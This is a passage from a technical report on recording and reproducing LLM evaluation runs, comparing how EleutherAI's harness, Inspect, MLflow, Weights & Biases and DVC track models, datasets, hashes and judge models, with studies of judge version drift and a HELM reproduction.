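EleutherAI's harness produces a single set of results with a description of the run attached. According to the source code in *Entry Points*, the description contains the model's name and arguments, any generation settings that the evaluator passed, the batch size, the device, any limit on the number of items, and the date. It also includes a Git hash, four random seeds, and information about the software environment and the tokenizer, which splits text into the units that a model processes. The results also contain each task's configuration and version, the number of items, and the number of worked examples in the prompt, according to *Python API*.

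The model arguments are only as exact as the evaluator made them. EleutherAI's own example includes "revision=main", which is a branch rather than a fixed commit. The harness also records any further details that the code for that type of model supplies, which may include a commit for the weights.

The harness records generation settings in two places. The run description contains the settings the evaluator passed, so its entry may be empty when the run used the task's own settings. Those are in the task's configuration, which the harness updates if the evaluator overrides them. An empty entry in the run description therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the settings are missing.

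The Git hash is harder to interpret than Inspect's revision entry because EleutherAI's documentation does not state which repository the hash comes from. If the evaluator starts the harness from a folder that belongs to another project, the hash may not identify the harness's code. The results also lack a dirty flag, so they do not show whether the evaluator edited a scoring rule without committing the change.

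The four seeds are for Python's random module, the numerical libraries NumPy and PyTorch, and the selection of worked examples. The default is 0 for Python's random module and 1234 for the other three. The seeds help reproduce a run on the evaluator's own computer, but they do not control how a company's server samples its answers.

The environment information has the same limitation, because it describes the computer that runs the harness, which may not be the one that runs a very large model. EleutherAI's *lm-eval 0.4.12* recommends hosting Llama 405B with vLLM, a separate serving program, and having the harness send requests to it. The server's vLLM version can affect the answers, but the harness's environment record may not include it.

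The harness can also save a model's responses in a cache and reuse them later. The description includes the path to the cache but not the dates of the responses in it. An evaluator could run the test in June and get answers the model gave in March, but the results would be dated June. If the model is behind a company's interface, this would hide any change the company made between March and June.

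### Hashes that depend on per-sample logging

The harness can compute a hash for each task that covers its test items, while Inspect's dataset entry has no such hash. How the evaluator runs the harness determines whether the record includes it. Version 0.4.8 code in a Hugging Face fork of the harness, from an upload titled *Add files using upload-large-folder tool*, shows how the hash is computed. For each item, the code joins the hashes of the source document, the finished prompt and the reference answer. It then joins the results for all items and hashes the combined text.

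This happens only if the harness has kept the individual samples. According to EleutherAI's *Evaluation Config*, command-line runs do not log samples by default and have no default path for saving results. The Python function logs samples by default, but it uses the component that computes the task hash only if the evaluator supplies it.

The same component hashes the system instruction and the chat template, the pattern that marks which parts of a prompt come from the user and which from the model. These two hashes do not require per-sample logging. The component also stores both texts in full, so the hashes mainly make comparison faster. In version 0.4.8 the combinations work out as follows:

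| How the evaluator runs the harness | Results file | Task hash | Hashes of system instruction and chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command line, default settings | No | No | No |
| Command line with an output path | Yes | No | Yes, if the run uses them |
| Command line with an output path and per-sample logging | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the run uses them |
| Python function, default settings | No, the calling program receives the results | No, but each sample has its own hashes | No |

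In version 0.4.8, the LM Evaluation Harness prints a warning and continues if it fails to save the results file, so an overnight script may finish without leaving a record. Later releases may behave differently. EleutherAI's *CLI Reference* still requires an output path for per-sample logging, and it describes options for sending results to Hugging Face or to Weights & Biases, a commercial experiment tracker.

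The task hash would have caught the Entity-Matching problem. It covers the text that the harness used, so it would have changed whether the cause was a new dataset or a new version of pandas. It also depends on the order of the items, and a run on the first 100 items has a different hash from a run on all of them. To find out whether a mismatch came from the items or the prompt template, the evaluator needs the hashes of the individual samples.

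LightEval, Hugging Face's harness, takes a similar approach. The *Lighteval documentation* describes a hash for every sample and a combined hash for each task. The summary in its example results file includes the task's hash and two counts for GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The original dataset has 1,319 problems, and the example run used one. A reader could tell from those counts that the score is meaningless.

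### The two harnesses compared

For EleutherAI's harness, "by default" in the table means the information appears in the results file once the evaluator sets an output path. "If configured" includes values an evaluator adds by hand.

| Dependency | Inspect | LM Evaluation Harness |
|---|---|---|
| Tested model | By default: name and arguments | By default: name and arguments, with more detail for some model types |
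| Test items | By default: location, IDs and full text. If configured: content hash | By default: task configuration and number of items. If configured: full text and hashes |
| System instruction | By default: in each sample's messages | By default: text and hash |
| Scaffold | By default: solver name and arguments | No separate entry |
| Sampling parameters | By default: values the evaluator specified | By default: values from the evaluator and the task |
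| Random seeds | If configured | By default: four seeds |
| Limits | By default: original values and later changes | By default: limit on the number of items |
| Environment image | By default: sandbox type and configuration file. If configured: digest | Not recorded |
| Serving software on another machine | If configured | If configured |
| Judge model | By default: name, if it has a role or is a scorer argument | If configured |
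| Task and scoring code | By default: task version, plus commit and dirty flag if the code is in Git | By default: task version and a Git hash of uncertain origin |
| Local software | By default: some package versions | By default: environment report |
| Model's answers | By default | If configured |
| Later edits to scores | By default, for edits through Inspect's functions | Not recorded |

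## How MLflow, Weights and Biases and DVC track runs and data

Harness logs usually describe one run each. Teams that do many runs often add an experiment tracker, a program that collects settings, results and files in one searchable place. These tools were built mainly for training models but also work for evaluations. The LM Evaluation Harness can send its results to Weights & Biases, and AuditKIT, the evaluation library from Arora and colleagues, can copy its run history to MLflow, an open-source tracker. DVC (Data Version Control) instead checks whether the files behind a result have changed since someone computed it.

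### What MLflow records automatically

If an evaluator's program is in a Git repository, MLflow automatically records the commit, the branch and the repository's address. Since version 3.4, evaluators can also switch on an experimental feature that saves uncommitted edits as a diff, which lists the changed lines. If someone had added a sentence to the grading prompt, the diff would show that sentence, whereas Inspect's dirty flag shows only that something changed. MLflow separates versions by branch, commit and whether there are uncommitted changes, so two different uncommitted edits to one commit may share a version.

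Settings and scores are mostly up to the evaluator. MLflow has one function for logging a parameter and another for logging a metric, plus automatic logging that the evaluator can turn on. For the 2,000 harmful requests, the code might look like this:

```
with mlflow.start_run():
    mlflow.log_param("temperature", 0.7)
    mlflow.log_param("judge", "lab/judge-march")
    mlflow.log_input(requests, context="evaluation")
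    # generate, judge and aggregate here
    mlflow.log_metric("compliance_rate", 0.01)
```

If an evaluator leaves out the line that records the judge, the record still looks normal. Each team also chooses its own parameter names, so a search can miss runs, as with roles in PROV.

Logging the dataset takes a separate call, "log_input". According to MLflow, the resulting entry contains the dataset's name, digest and source. Depending on the type of dataset, it can also include the column types and a short profile, such as the number of rows. The entry doesn't contain the data itself, so the evaluator has to keep the file somewhere else. MLflow's own evaluation function logs the dataset automatically, but an evaluator who uses a separate harness has to add the call.

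### Which rows the dataset digest covers

MLflow's digest does not always cover the whole dataset. What it covers depends on how the evaluator supplies the data.

| Type of dataset | What the digest covers | A change it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face dataset | The first 10,000 rows | An edit to row 10,001 |
| Spark table | The query that produces the table | New contents behind the same query |
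| Metadata-only dataset | Name, source and column types | New contents at the same address |

For Hugging Face datasets, MLflow's source code passes only the first 10,000 rows to the hashing function. The 2,000 harmful requests fit within this limit. In a test with 12,000 requests, someone could rewrite or delete the last 2,000 without changing the digest, although deleting them would lower the row count in the profile.

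For data in Spark, a system for processing very large tables on many computers, MLflow hashes the query instead of the records because, according to a comment in its code, this is much more efficient. This is reasonable for a huge training set, but an evaluator usually cares about the records. Delta tables, which keep numbered versions of their data, are less of a problem because MLflow also stores the version number.

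According to MLflow, the digest of a pandas table is based on the data's content and structure. An evaluator with a very long table can check whether every row affects the digest by changing the last row and recomputing it.

The evaluation function adds another hash, which is much weaker. According to MLflow's source code, it covers the column names, the number of rows, and the contents of only the first five and last five rows. (A comment in the same file gives 20 rows at each end, but the code uses five.) Suppose the maintainers reword 12 of the 2,000 requests, scattered at random. The chance that at least one of them is among the ten hashed rows is

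1 − (1990/2000 × 1989/1999 × … × 1979/1989) ≈ 6%

The hash would therefore miss the correction about 94% of the time. MLflow keeps this hash separate from the digest, so an evaluator comparing two runs should use the digest. The functions for pandas, Spark and Hugging Face data also accept a digest computed by the evaluator, which can cover every row.

### Weights & Biases artifacts

Weights & Biases automatically saves the Git commit, a file with any uncommitted changes to tracked files, the command that started the run, and a list of installed Python packages. Evaluators log settings and scores themselves, as in MLflow.

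Weights and Biases stores data as artifacts, which are versioned collections of files. Artifacts are content-addressed, meaning that the system identifies new data by hashing the files' contents. For example, the first upload of a set of harmful requests becomes version v0. Uploading identical files again does not create a new version, but uploading them with a single request changed creates v1.

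Each artifact also has the alias "latest", which moves to the newest version automatically. If an evaluation program loads "requests:latest" in March and again in June, it may get v0 in March and v1 in June. Weights & Biases links each run to the version it actually received, so the March record still leads to v0. But the program's code contains only "latest", so a colleague who reruns it will get the newest version. Specifying "requests:v0" in the code avoids this.

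These links make up a lineage graph of runs and artifacts. Calls to "use_artifact" record a run's inputs and calls to "log_artifact" record its outputs, which correspond roughly to "used" and "wasGeneratedBy" in PROV. Users can query the graph for the same kinds of information as in PROV, such as which runs used v0 of the requests. If the program reads a file from disk without calling "use_artifact", the graph has no link to that file.

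The graph's detail also depends on how the evaluator divides the work into runs. If a single run covers generation, judging and aggregation, the graph shows one box with all the inputs on one side and all the outputs on the other. A reader cannot tell that a new grading prompt does not affect the stored answers. Three separate runs, with the answers and labels saved as artifacts in between, would show this.

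An artifact can also refer to files in outside storage instead of containing copies of them. Weights & Biases then stores the files' addresses and, for common storage services, their checksums. A checksum mismatch can reveal that someone has overwritten a file, but the old contents are gone unless the storage service kept them.

### How DVC finds out-of-date stages

A DVC pipeline is a series of stages in which the output of one stage can be the input of another. The evaluator describes the stages in dvc.yaml. According to DVC, a stage requires only a command, but the evaluator can also declare dependencies (the files the command reads) and outputs (the files it writes).

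When the pipeline runs, DVC records the state of each stage in a second file, dvc.lock. In DagsHub's *dvc.lock*, from a project on a machine learning hosting site, each dependency has a path, a size and an MD5 hash. One entry uses a single hash for a folder of 112,128 files, about 45 gigabytes in all, and another covers a settings file of 177 bytes.

The command "dvc status" then looks for differences:

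1. Read the stages, commands and declared files from dvc.yaml.
2. Find the current hash of each declared file.
3. Compare the commands and hashes with those in dvc.lock.
4. Name every stage with a difference, and the file that caused it.

If nothing differs, DVC prints "Data and pipelines are up to date." In quiet mode, the command prints nothing and returns 0 if everything matches and 1 otherwise, according to a copy of the manual hosted on Mintlify. A short script could run the check every night and email the team if anything differs.

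### One changed file in a four-stage pipeline

The test of harmful requests can be divided into four stages. The first selects the English requests from a larger file and inserts them into a prompt template.

| Stage | Declared dependencies | Output |
|---|---|---|
| prepare | prepare.py, requests.jsonl | prompts.jsonl |
| generate | generate.py, settings.yaml, prompts.jsonl | answers.jsonl |
| judge | judge.py, grading_prompt.txt, prompts.jsonl, answers.jsonl | labels.jsonl |
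| aggregate | aggregate.py, labels.jsonl | score.json |

In dvc.yaml, the first stage looks like this:

```
stages:
  prepare:
    cmd: python prepare.py
    deps:
      - prepare.py
      - requests.jsonl
    outs:
      - prompts.jsonl
```

The evaluator runs the pipeline in March and gets a score of 1.0%. In June the dataset's maintainers reword 12 requests, and the evaluator replaces requests.jsonl with the new file. The new file's hash doesn't match the one in dvc.lock, so "dvc status" lists the "prepare" stage.

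It does not name the other three, because nobody has rerun "prepare" yet, so prompts.jsonl is still the March file and its hash still matches. The score is still out of date because it depends on the old wording. If the evaluator checks only the "aggregate" stage, DVC checks aggregate.py, labels.jsonl and score.json and reports no changes. The option "--with-deps" fixes this by making DVC search backward from the chosen stage through everything it depends on, including "prepare". This is a small version of PROV's backward query.

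To update the score, the evaluator uses "dvc repro", which goes through the stages in order and reruns those that have changed:

1. "Prepare" runs and writes a prompts.jsonl with 12 different lines.
2. "Generate" now has a changed dependency, so it sends the prompts to the model and writes new answers.
3. "Judge" runs because both the prompts and the answers have changed.
4. "Aggregate" runs if any label has changed.

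If the 12 reworded requests were all in French, "prepare" would still leave them out and write an identical prompts.jsonl. DVC would skip the other three stages, so the March score would stay the same.

DVC compares whole files, so it cannot limit the rerun to the 12 changed requests. If one line in prompts.jsonl changes, the "generate" stage sends all 2,000 prompts again. At a temperature of 0.7, the model may answer the 1,988 unchanged prompts differently, so part of any change in the score may be chance. The evaluator can roughly estimate how much by comparing the old and new labels for those 1,988 requests. Alternatively, the evaluator can write generate.py to reuse stored answers for unchanged prompts.

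### A judge outside the pipeline file

In this pipeline, judge.py sends each answer to a model that a company hosts under the name "judge-latest". In June, the company points that name at a new snapshot. No file on the evaluator's computer changes, so every hash matches and DVC reports that the pipeline is up to date. If the new snapshot would label 34 of the stored answers as compliance instead of 20, DVC does not alert the evaluator. Running "dvc repro" does not rerun the judge either, because DVC skips stages whose declared files and commands are unchanged.

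DVC's message means only that the declared files and commands match the lock file. DVC does not detect a new version of the serving software, a provider's new safety classifier, or an updated Python library unless the evaluator has declared a file that changes along with it.

The evaluator can write the judge's name in a settings file and declare that file as a dependency of the "judge" stage. DVC will then detect when a colleague switches to a different judge, but not when the company points the alias "judge-latest" to a different model, because the text in the file stays the same. A fixed model ID is better, though the evaluator still has to trust the company not to change the model behind it.

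DVC also lets the evaluator mark a stage as always changed, which makes it run every time. The evaluator could use an inexpensive stage of this kind to ask the company which snapshot the alias refers to and save the reply in a file that the "judge" stage depends on. This works only if the company provides that information.

### Dataset revisions and Croissant

An evaluator who loads a dataset from Hugging Face can specify its commit as the "revision". MLflow has a matching field in its dataset entry, but the evaluator has to fill it in. MLflow takes the loaded data and the revision as separate arguments and does not compare them, so an evaluator can load one revision and record another. Croissant, a standard format for describing machine learning datasets, stores such details in a machine-readable file, which can list a dataset's version, the address and hash of each source file, and how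 the contents become records with named fields. Batzner and colleagues modeled their common format for evaluation results on Croissant. A Croissant description or a commit identifies what the publisher released, but not which items a particular run selected from it.

### The HELM reproduction

The reproduction study by Batzner and colleagues shows how much this can matter. They repeated published HELM runs on their own computers, testing three models (Pythia-6.9B, Vicuna-7B v1.3 and Falcon-7B) on fourteen benchmarks, for 42 comparisons. All the benchmarks use a single prompt and response per item.

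They hashed each item's finished prompt together with its first correct reference answer, matched published items to new ones with the same hash, and counted how often the two scores were equal. Scores can be equal even when the text differs, since two different wrong answers both score zero.

The matching worked for 39 of the 42 comparisons. The three failures were all on Entity-Matching, where the change in pandas's row order had given the two runs different product pairs under the same item numbers.

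Batzner and colleagues confirmed the cause by running HELM in two software environments. They got the published set of items with pandas 2.0.3 and an older NumPy, and their own set with pandas 2.3.3 and a newer NumPy. The two sets again shared none of their 1,000 items. If they had matched items by number instead of by hash, they would have compared scores on unrelated questions.

Among the other 39 comparisons, the largest discrepancy was for Pythia on SyntheticReasoning-Natural, a test of logical reasoning. The prompts matched, but the published answers were empty and scored zero. The model's original output had begun with a line break, which was also the stop sequence, so HELM cut off the whole answer. The new run produced answers that were not empty, and some were correct. HELM had apparently sent the original requests to the hosting company Together AI, whereas Batzner and colleagues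 ran the model locally. The shared records included the empty answers but not where the model had run, so the researchers had to work that out from HELM's own files and code.

On WikiFact, where random sampling makes some disagreement normal, the scores agreed for 92.2% of the items and metrics with Pythia, 92.0% with Vicuna and 92.7% with Falcon. If a model has probability p of scoring 1 on an item, two independent runs agree on that item with probability

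p² + (1 − p)²

With p = 0.1 for every item, the runs would agree 82% of the time. If the model instead always succeeded on a tenth of the items and always failed on the rest, its average would be the same, but the runs would agree every time. For a given average, agreement rises by twice the variance of p across items. Agreement of 92% is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much the items differ in difficulty. It also does not show how far the average score moved, because gains on some items can cancel losses on others.

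The runs also differed on WikiFact. The instructions asked for five answers per item. The new run saved five, but the published files contain only one. One metric gives credit if any of the five is correct, so the new run had more chances to score. Batzner and colleagues consider the observed agreement consistent with random sampling, though small software differences may also have contributed.

Several other comparisons, mostly those involving Pythia, did not fully agree. The answers themselves had changed, and Batzner and colleagues could not determine whether the model files, numerical precision, tokenizer or serving software caused this. The study covered only three fairly small and old models, so it does not show how often such problems occur in general.

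### Hashing the items as well as the file

Hashing the source files would not have caught the Entity-Matching problem, because the files were the same. MLflow's digest would have caught it if the evaluator had logged the 1,000 selected items, but not if they had logged the original product tables. In DVC, "dvc status" would report no change unless someone had declared a file listing the versions of pandas and other libraries. But rerunning the selection stage would write a different set of items, and the new output hash in dvc.lock would reveal the problem.

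Evaluators should therefore hash the items that the model actually received, and keep a hash of the source file as well. Together the two hashes help to locate a change:

| Source file | Items used | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | The test items have not changed |
| Same | Different | The selection, the prompt template or a library has changed |
| Different | Same | The edit affected only unused rows or the file's format |
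| Different | Different | The data has changed, and perhaps the processing too |

Hashing each item separately gives more information than hashing the whole set once. If 1,988 of 2,000 hashes match between two runs, the evaluator can compare the runs on those items and examine the other 12. If none match, the likely causes are a new prompt template or a different selection of items. A second hash of each request, computed without the template, distinguishes between these causes.

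The hash should cover everything the scoring uses. Batzner and colleagues include only the first correct answer, so if the maintainers added a second acceptable answer, some scores could rise but the hash would stay the same.

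## Identifying the judge model behind a score

Hashes of the test items let a reader check what a judge graded, but identifying the judge is harder. In the test of 2,000 harmful requests, the log may contain only a name such as "judge-latest". *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) defines a judge as the combination of the model's weights, the chat template, the rubric (the grading criteria), the decoding settings, the parser that turns the model's text into a label, and the software that serves the model. Changing any of these creates a different judge, even if the name stays the same.

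### The parts of a judge

The table divides the judge into parts that an evaluator can record separately.

| Part of the judge | A change that could alter labels under the same reported name |
|---|---|
| Requested model name | The provider points "judge-latest" at a new snapshot |
| Model name in the response | A fallback model answers, and the evaluator's program does not save its name |
| Access route | A hosting company adds a content filter or compresses the weights |
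| System prompt | Someone adds "be strict" to the general instructions |
| Rubric | Partial answers to a harmful request now count as compliance |
| Answer order | A judge comparing two answers sees them in the opposite order |
| Sampling parameters | A lower output limit cuts the judge off before its verdict |
| Parser | The program starts to treat unreadable verdicts as refusals |

Rewording a rubric can greatly change one judge model's verdicts and barely affect another's. Usami and colleagues took 102 questions from RewardBench 2, a test that supplies a better and a worse answer to each question, and asked Qwen2.5-32B to pick the better one. They showed each pair in both orders, which gave 204 verdicts per rubric. Under a neutral rubric, the model chose correctly 168 times and declared one tie. Under a stricter rubric, which allowed it to choose an answer only if that answer had a material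 advantage, it chose correctly 120 times and declared 67 ties. The same change barely affected Qwen3.8, which chose correctly 185 times under the neutral rubric and 183 times under the strict one.

Accuracy also varied with the order of the replies. Under the strict rubric, Qwen2.5-32B was right 46% of the time in one order and 72% in the other, although Usami and colleagues could not rule out effects of earlier calls or changes in the serving software. Reply order is not a problem when a judge labels one reply at a time, as in the test of harmful requests.

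Many judge prompts come with a software package, so evaluators may not notice when a judge's instructions change. Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, compared two releases of DeepEval, a popular evaluation framework, and found changes in three prompts. The later release corrected how one prompt describes the direction of its scale and removed the phrase "otherwise I WILL DIE" from the other two. Identifying the judge therefore includes identifying the package version.

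The access route can affect whether the judge returns a label. *Who Drifted* (2026) examines how to tell a change in the judge from a change in the tested system. In one experiment, the same judge model regraded stored answers under a harsher prompt. A content filter on the judge's endpoint, the address where a company serves a model, blocked three of 1,498 answers from one dataset, and the researchers reused the earlier scores for those three. Replies to harmful requests are more likely to trigger such a filter, so the log should list any missing labels and what replaced them.

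A small parser bug can distort scores more than a change of judge model. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), a study of whether models abandon their answers when a user objects, the judge's possible verdicts included CORRECT and INCORRECT. The parser searched for CORRECT first, which also matches INCORRECT, so it counted every wrong answer as right. The researchers noticed because a model with only 1.5 billion parameters appeared to score 100% on a trivia test. They had stored the transcripts, so they could correct the labels in minutes rather than spend hours generating new answers. Similarly, a parser that searches for "complied" would also match "not complied".

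A parser can also work as intended and still reject good verdicts. Devstral Small 2, another judge that Usami and colleagues tested, put 211 of its 612 verdicts inside code fences (marks that set off code from other text), and the parser rejected all 211. Of these, 188 came under the neutral rubric and 23 under the strict one, so changing the rubric changed how many verdicts the parser could read.

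A parser and a judge model usually find the same verdict in an output that states one. *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (2026), which tests whether models can find security flaws in code, compared a parser with three judge models reading the same stored outputs. Where an output contained a verdict line, the judges' median agreement with that line was between 96.8% and 99.9%. The exception was a version of gpt-oss-20b modified to stop it from refusing requests. Its text often contradicted its verdict line, and its score rose from 0.006 with the parser to between 0.16 and 0.18 with the judges.

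A judge may give a different label on a second run even if nothing in the table changes. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) measured this for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 on Arena-Hard, a test that compares pairs of answers. One version changed its verdict on 5.16% of items and the other on 14.71%. Fixing the version does not remove this variation, so an evaluator should repeat at least some of the judging to measure it.

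### Requested and served names

An evaluator's program requests a model by name, and the service's response often includes the name of the model that answered, called the served name. If the program requests the alias "judge-latest" and the served name is that of the March snapshot, the log should contain both names, because the alias alone does not identify the snapshot.

The served name is still only the provider's claim about which model ran, and Usami and colleagues treat it that way rather than as a verified digest of the weights. For two judges they ran on their own computers, they hashed the installed model files instead.

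A date in the model's name helps identify the judge, but not every provider includes one. *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (2026) uses dated names for OpenAI's models but could not do so for Anthropic's or Google's. It therefore treats results from undated judges as measurements of those judges on the days they were used, in April and May 2026. This is sensible, although an undated name such as claude-sonnet-4-6 can also refer to a fixed snapshot.

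Some evaluators include the judge model in the score's name. *ROSE* (2026), a metric for systems that turn questions into database queries, tags each score with the judge model and its release month, so "o3-2504" means OpenAI's o3 from April 2025. Old scores keep their tag when the maintainers adopt a new judge, which makes it harder to compare scores from two judges by accident. The tag does not record the rubric, the parser or the date of the run.

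### What JudgeArena's hashes catch

*JudgeArena* records much more of the judge than its name. By default, the framework asks the judge to score two answers, A and B, from 0 to 10. It then converts the scores into a probability that B is better:

P(B is better) = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.3 × (score of B − score of A)))

Scores of 9 for A and 10 for B give a 57% probability that B is better, while scores of 1 and 10 give 94%. Changing the 0.3 multiplier on the score difference would change these probabilities even if the judge's text stayed the same. JudgeArena records the commit of its own code, which would help a reader find such a change.

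Each run also saves three hashes:

| What JudgeArena hashes | What the hash catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The judge's system prompt | Any edit to the general instructions | Instructions that a provider adds on its side |
| The template for the user's message | A new rubric, or a request to explain the scores | Changes to the answers that fill the template |
| The numbers of the sampled items | A different selection of items | New text under the same item numbers |

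The third hash would not have caught the Entity-Matching problem, so an evaluator who uses JudgeArena should hash the items' text as well.

A mismatch in prompt hashes may not matter. The JudgeArena researchers translated the judge's prompts into Arabic, Polish, Ukrainian and Chinese, then judged the same answers from eight models again. No model's win rate moved by more than 0.02 in any of these languages. A translated template has a completely different hash from the English one, so only comparing the scores could show how small the effect was.

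None of the three hashes covers the judge's weights. JudgeArena's example record lists the judge as "VLLM/org/Judge-8B". The prefix means that the program vLLM ran the model on the evaluator's own hardware. In that case, the evaluator could hash the weight files and add the hash to the record. If a provider serves the model, nobody outside the company can hash the weights.

This limitation also affects models with public weights. The judge in the framework's own case study was Gemma 4 31B, which anyone can download, but the researchers reached it through OpenRouter, an intermediary that offers many companies' models. If the host had replaced the weights with a compressed copy, the record's entries for the prompts, items, commit and command would all have stayed the same. JudgeArena's documented fields include the requested judge but not the model name the service returned, so the record might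 not show a substitution even if the service reported it.

### Twelve judges and five version changes

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) measured how much scores shift when the model version changes but the rubric does not. Twelve judges from four companies scored 977 Brazilian student essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000, at least three times each. Eleven of them also scored 1,400 essays in English. Sunkavalli pre-registered the study, fixing the hypotheses and the analysis before collecting the data. The only evidence for the plan's date comes from Sunkavalli's own repository.

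The judges included five pairs of older and newer models. On the Brazilian essays, the average score changed as follows:

| Older and newer judge | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five changes were statistically significant at a 1% threshold adjusted for testing several pairs. The two Sonnet updates moved scores in opposite directions, so an evaluator could not have predicted the second change from the first. If an alias had moved from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two school years, students would have appeared to get 133 points worse even if their writing had not changed.

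Agreement with human graders clearly changed in four of the five pairs, contrary to Sunkavalli's expectation of "silent drift", in which the average score moves but agreement stays the same. An evaluator who regularly compares a judge's scores with human labels therefore has some chance of noticing a new version, though tracking the average score on fixed essays worked better.

These differences are between versions publicly labeled as distinct, so they do not show how often providers change a model under one name. Sunkavalli also reached every judge through Amazon's Bedrock service, so the serving software may have contributed. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) removes some of this uncertainty by using public weights. The researchers replaced Mistral-Small 3.1 with 3.2 as a judge of research proposals and kept the prompts and score threshold the same. After the switch, 59% of the proposals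 in the top 30% were different, and the new judge gave the same score to 93% of all proposals.

Temperature had less effect on the average. For the 11 judges that Sunkavalli tested at both 0 and 0.7, the average score moved by at most nine points. The higher temperature caused much of the variation between repeated scores for the same essay, so it affects an individual student's score more than a class average.

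### The 12 essays sent at three points

Some of the model names in Sunkavalli's study were mutable aliases, so the model behind a name could have changed partway through. To check for this, Sunkavalli planned to have every judge score the same 12 essays at temperature 0, at the start of data collection, at the boundary between days and at the end. A shift in the pattern of scores would have halted the study.

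In one of these checks, all 12 requests to Claude Sonnet 4 failed because its provider had classified it as a legacy model and closed it to accounts like Sunkavalli's. This happened after the model had scored the Brazilian essays but before it could score the English ones. Any ordinary request would also have failed, so this result does not show that the 12 essays can detect a silent change. The model's only successful check came 2.8 minutes before it scored its last Brazilian essay, so the start of its run was unchecked.

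Sunkavalli later used the existing scores to estimate how many essays such a check needs. Scoring 20 essays with both versions would detect four of the five changes at least 86% of the time, with a false alarm rate of about 5%. Detecting the 19-point change between the two Opus versions would take about 100 essays.

### The same model name a year later

Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, examined whether a model under the same name still behaves the same after a year. In this fairness audit, the models acted as investors, deciding whether to fund a startup and how much to give it, rather than grading other models' answers. This resembles judging in one important way, because a provider's model gives verdicts on fixed texts that someone later relies on.

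The founder's name and university varied while the business pitch stayed the same. Facchini collected the data in three waves:

| Date | Models | Calls |
|---|---|---|
| September 14, 2025 | 4 | 21,600 |
| September 14, 2026 | 6 | 32,400 |
| October 18–19, 2026 | 6, each on six pitches | 194,400 |

Of the first four models, only OpenAI's gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 was still available by the same name and access route in the second wave. It received the same prompts both times. In 2025 it gave founders from elite universities an average of €16,950 more than other founders, and a year later €12,966 more. Its preference for French over white American names disappeared.

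The overall pattern of nine such effects changed significantly in a joint test (p = 0.005). No single change was significant in the stricter analysis, which corrects for the nine tests and allows for differences between individual names. In October 2026, five weeks after the second wave, the elite-university effect was almost the same as in September. This makes a real change over the year plausible, but one repeat gives little information about how much the model normally varies between days.

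Facchini's program did not save the served model names in the first wave. The code shows which models the program requested, and billing records support this for three of the four, with token counts within a few percent of the study's own. For gpt-4.1, the only model in the year-long comparison, OpenAI's usage history no longer went back far enough, so the code is the only evidence of which model the program used.

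Facchini distinguishes "version drift", in which the provider changes how it delivers the same model, for example by adding a safety filter, from "product drift", in which it replaces or removes the model. Version drift is the natural reading of the gpt-4.1 result because the dated name is supposed to refer to one fixed model, but Facchini calls this an interpretation, not an identified cause. A new filter and an unannounced substitution could change the answers in the same way. According to its documentation, OpenAI makes infrastructure changes a few times a year that can affect an unchanged model's output, but Facchini found no document that places such a change between the two waves.

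A served name from 2025 could have revealed a substitution if the service reported it openly, but a matching name would not have settled the question. In the later waves, Facchini saved both names for every call and they always matched, yet claude-fable-5-1's preference for elite universities rose from 0.71 to 0.88 standard deviations in five weeks. Facchini cannot tell whether this was a lasting change or normal variation between runs. The service's speed also changed during the October run. The first five repetitions took 48 minutes, and the other twenty took only 18.

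Providers announce some model substitutions publicly. Google announced in a changelog that from October 8, 2026 it would send requests for gemini-3.7-flash to gemini-3.8-flash. According to Facchini, the model's response does not disclose the substitution. But the third wave of the study requested gemini-3.8-flash directly, so the study did not observe which model name is returned for a redirected request.

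Evaluators may also get less notice of a judge model's retirement than they expect. OpenAI and Mistral each state a six-month notice period for generally available models, but gave about three months for the models in this study. An evaluator who wants to compare an old judge with its successor should do so as soon as the provider announces the retirement.

### Why a name that can move is still worth logging

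An undated model name is of little use on its own, because a provider may point the name at another model or change the model without renaming it. If the record also includes the date, the answers and the label for each answer, an evaluator can rescore the answers with another judge and narrow down when the original judge changed.

Suppose the evaluator sends the 2,000 stored replies to "judge-latest" several times, with these invented results:

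| Date | Replies labeled as compliance | Labels that differ from March 14 |
|---|---|---|
| March 14 | 20 | – |
| March 15 | 20 | 2 |
| May 1 | 21 | 3 |
| June 1 | 34 | 16 |

The repeat on March 15 shows roughly how much the judge's scores normally vary. The May 1 result is similar, but the June 1 result is not, so the judge probably changed between those two dates. The evaluator should rescore other tests that used this judge after June 1 before comparing them with earlier ones. The dates of individual calls show which tests were scored in May and could therefore fall on either side of the change. The method can miss a change that the provider reversed before the next check.

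Storing each label is much better than storing only the totals. If the totals are 20 and 34, anywhere from 14 to 54 labels may have changed, because the two judges may agree on all of the original 20 replies or on none. With the individual labels, the evaluator can see that 16 changed and read those replies, even if the provider has since retired the old judge.

Checking only some of the replies is cheaper but less reliable. If a new judge changes 14 of the 2,000 labels, the chance that a random sample of 100 replies includes none of them is

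1900/2000 × 1899/1999 × … × 1887/1987 ≈ 49%

The check would therefore miss the change about half the time. Borderline replies, such as sarcastic refusals, work better than random ones because a new judge is more likely to label them differently.

More general tests for hidden changes use a similar idea. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) needs only the model's output text. It searches for inputs whose outputs change sharply after even tiny modifications to a model, then keeps sending them to the service. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) uses the probabilities that some services return with each token, and in experiments it detected a single step of further training from one input token and one output token. Both methods can help date a change, but the evaluator still has to rescore stored answers to find out whether the change affects the labels.

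## METR's change of agent scaffold and task suite

An evaluator can rescore stored answers after changing the judge model, but has to rerun the tested model after changing the scaffold, because the scaffold affects how the agent produces its answers. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reran models in January 2026 after changing both its tasks and the software that ran them. One model's result rose by 55% and another's fell by 57%, although the models were supposedly unchanged.

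### What a time horizon measures

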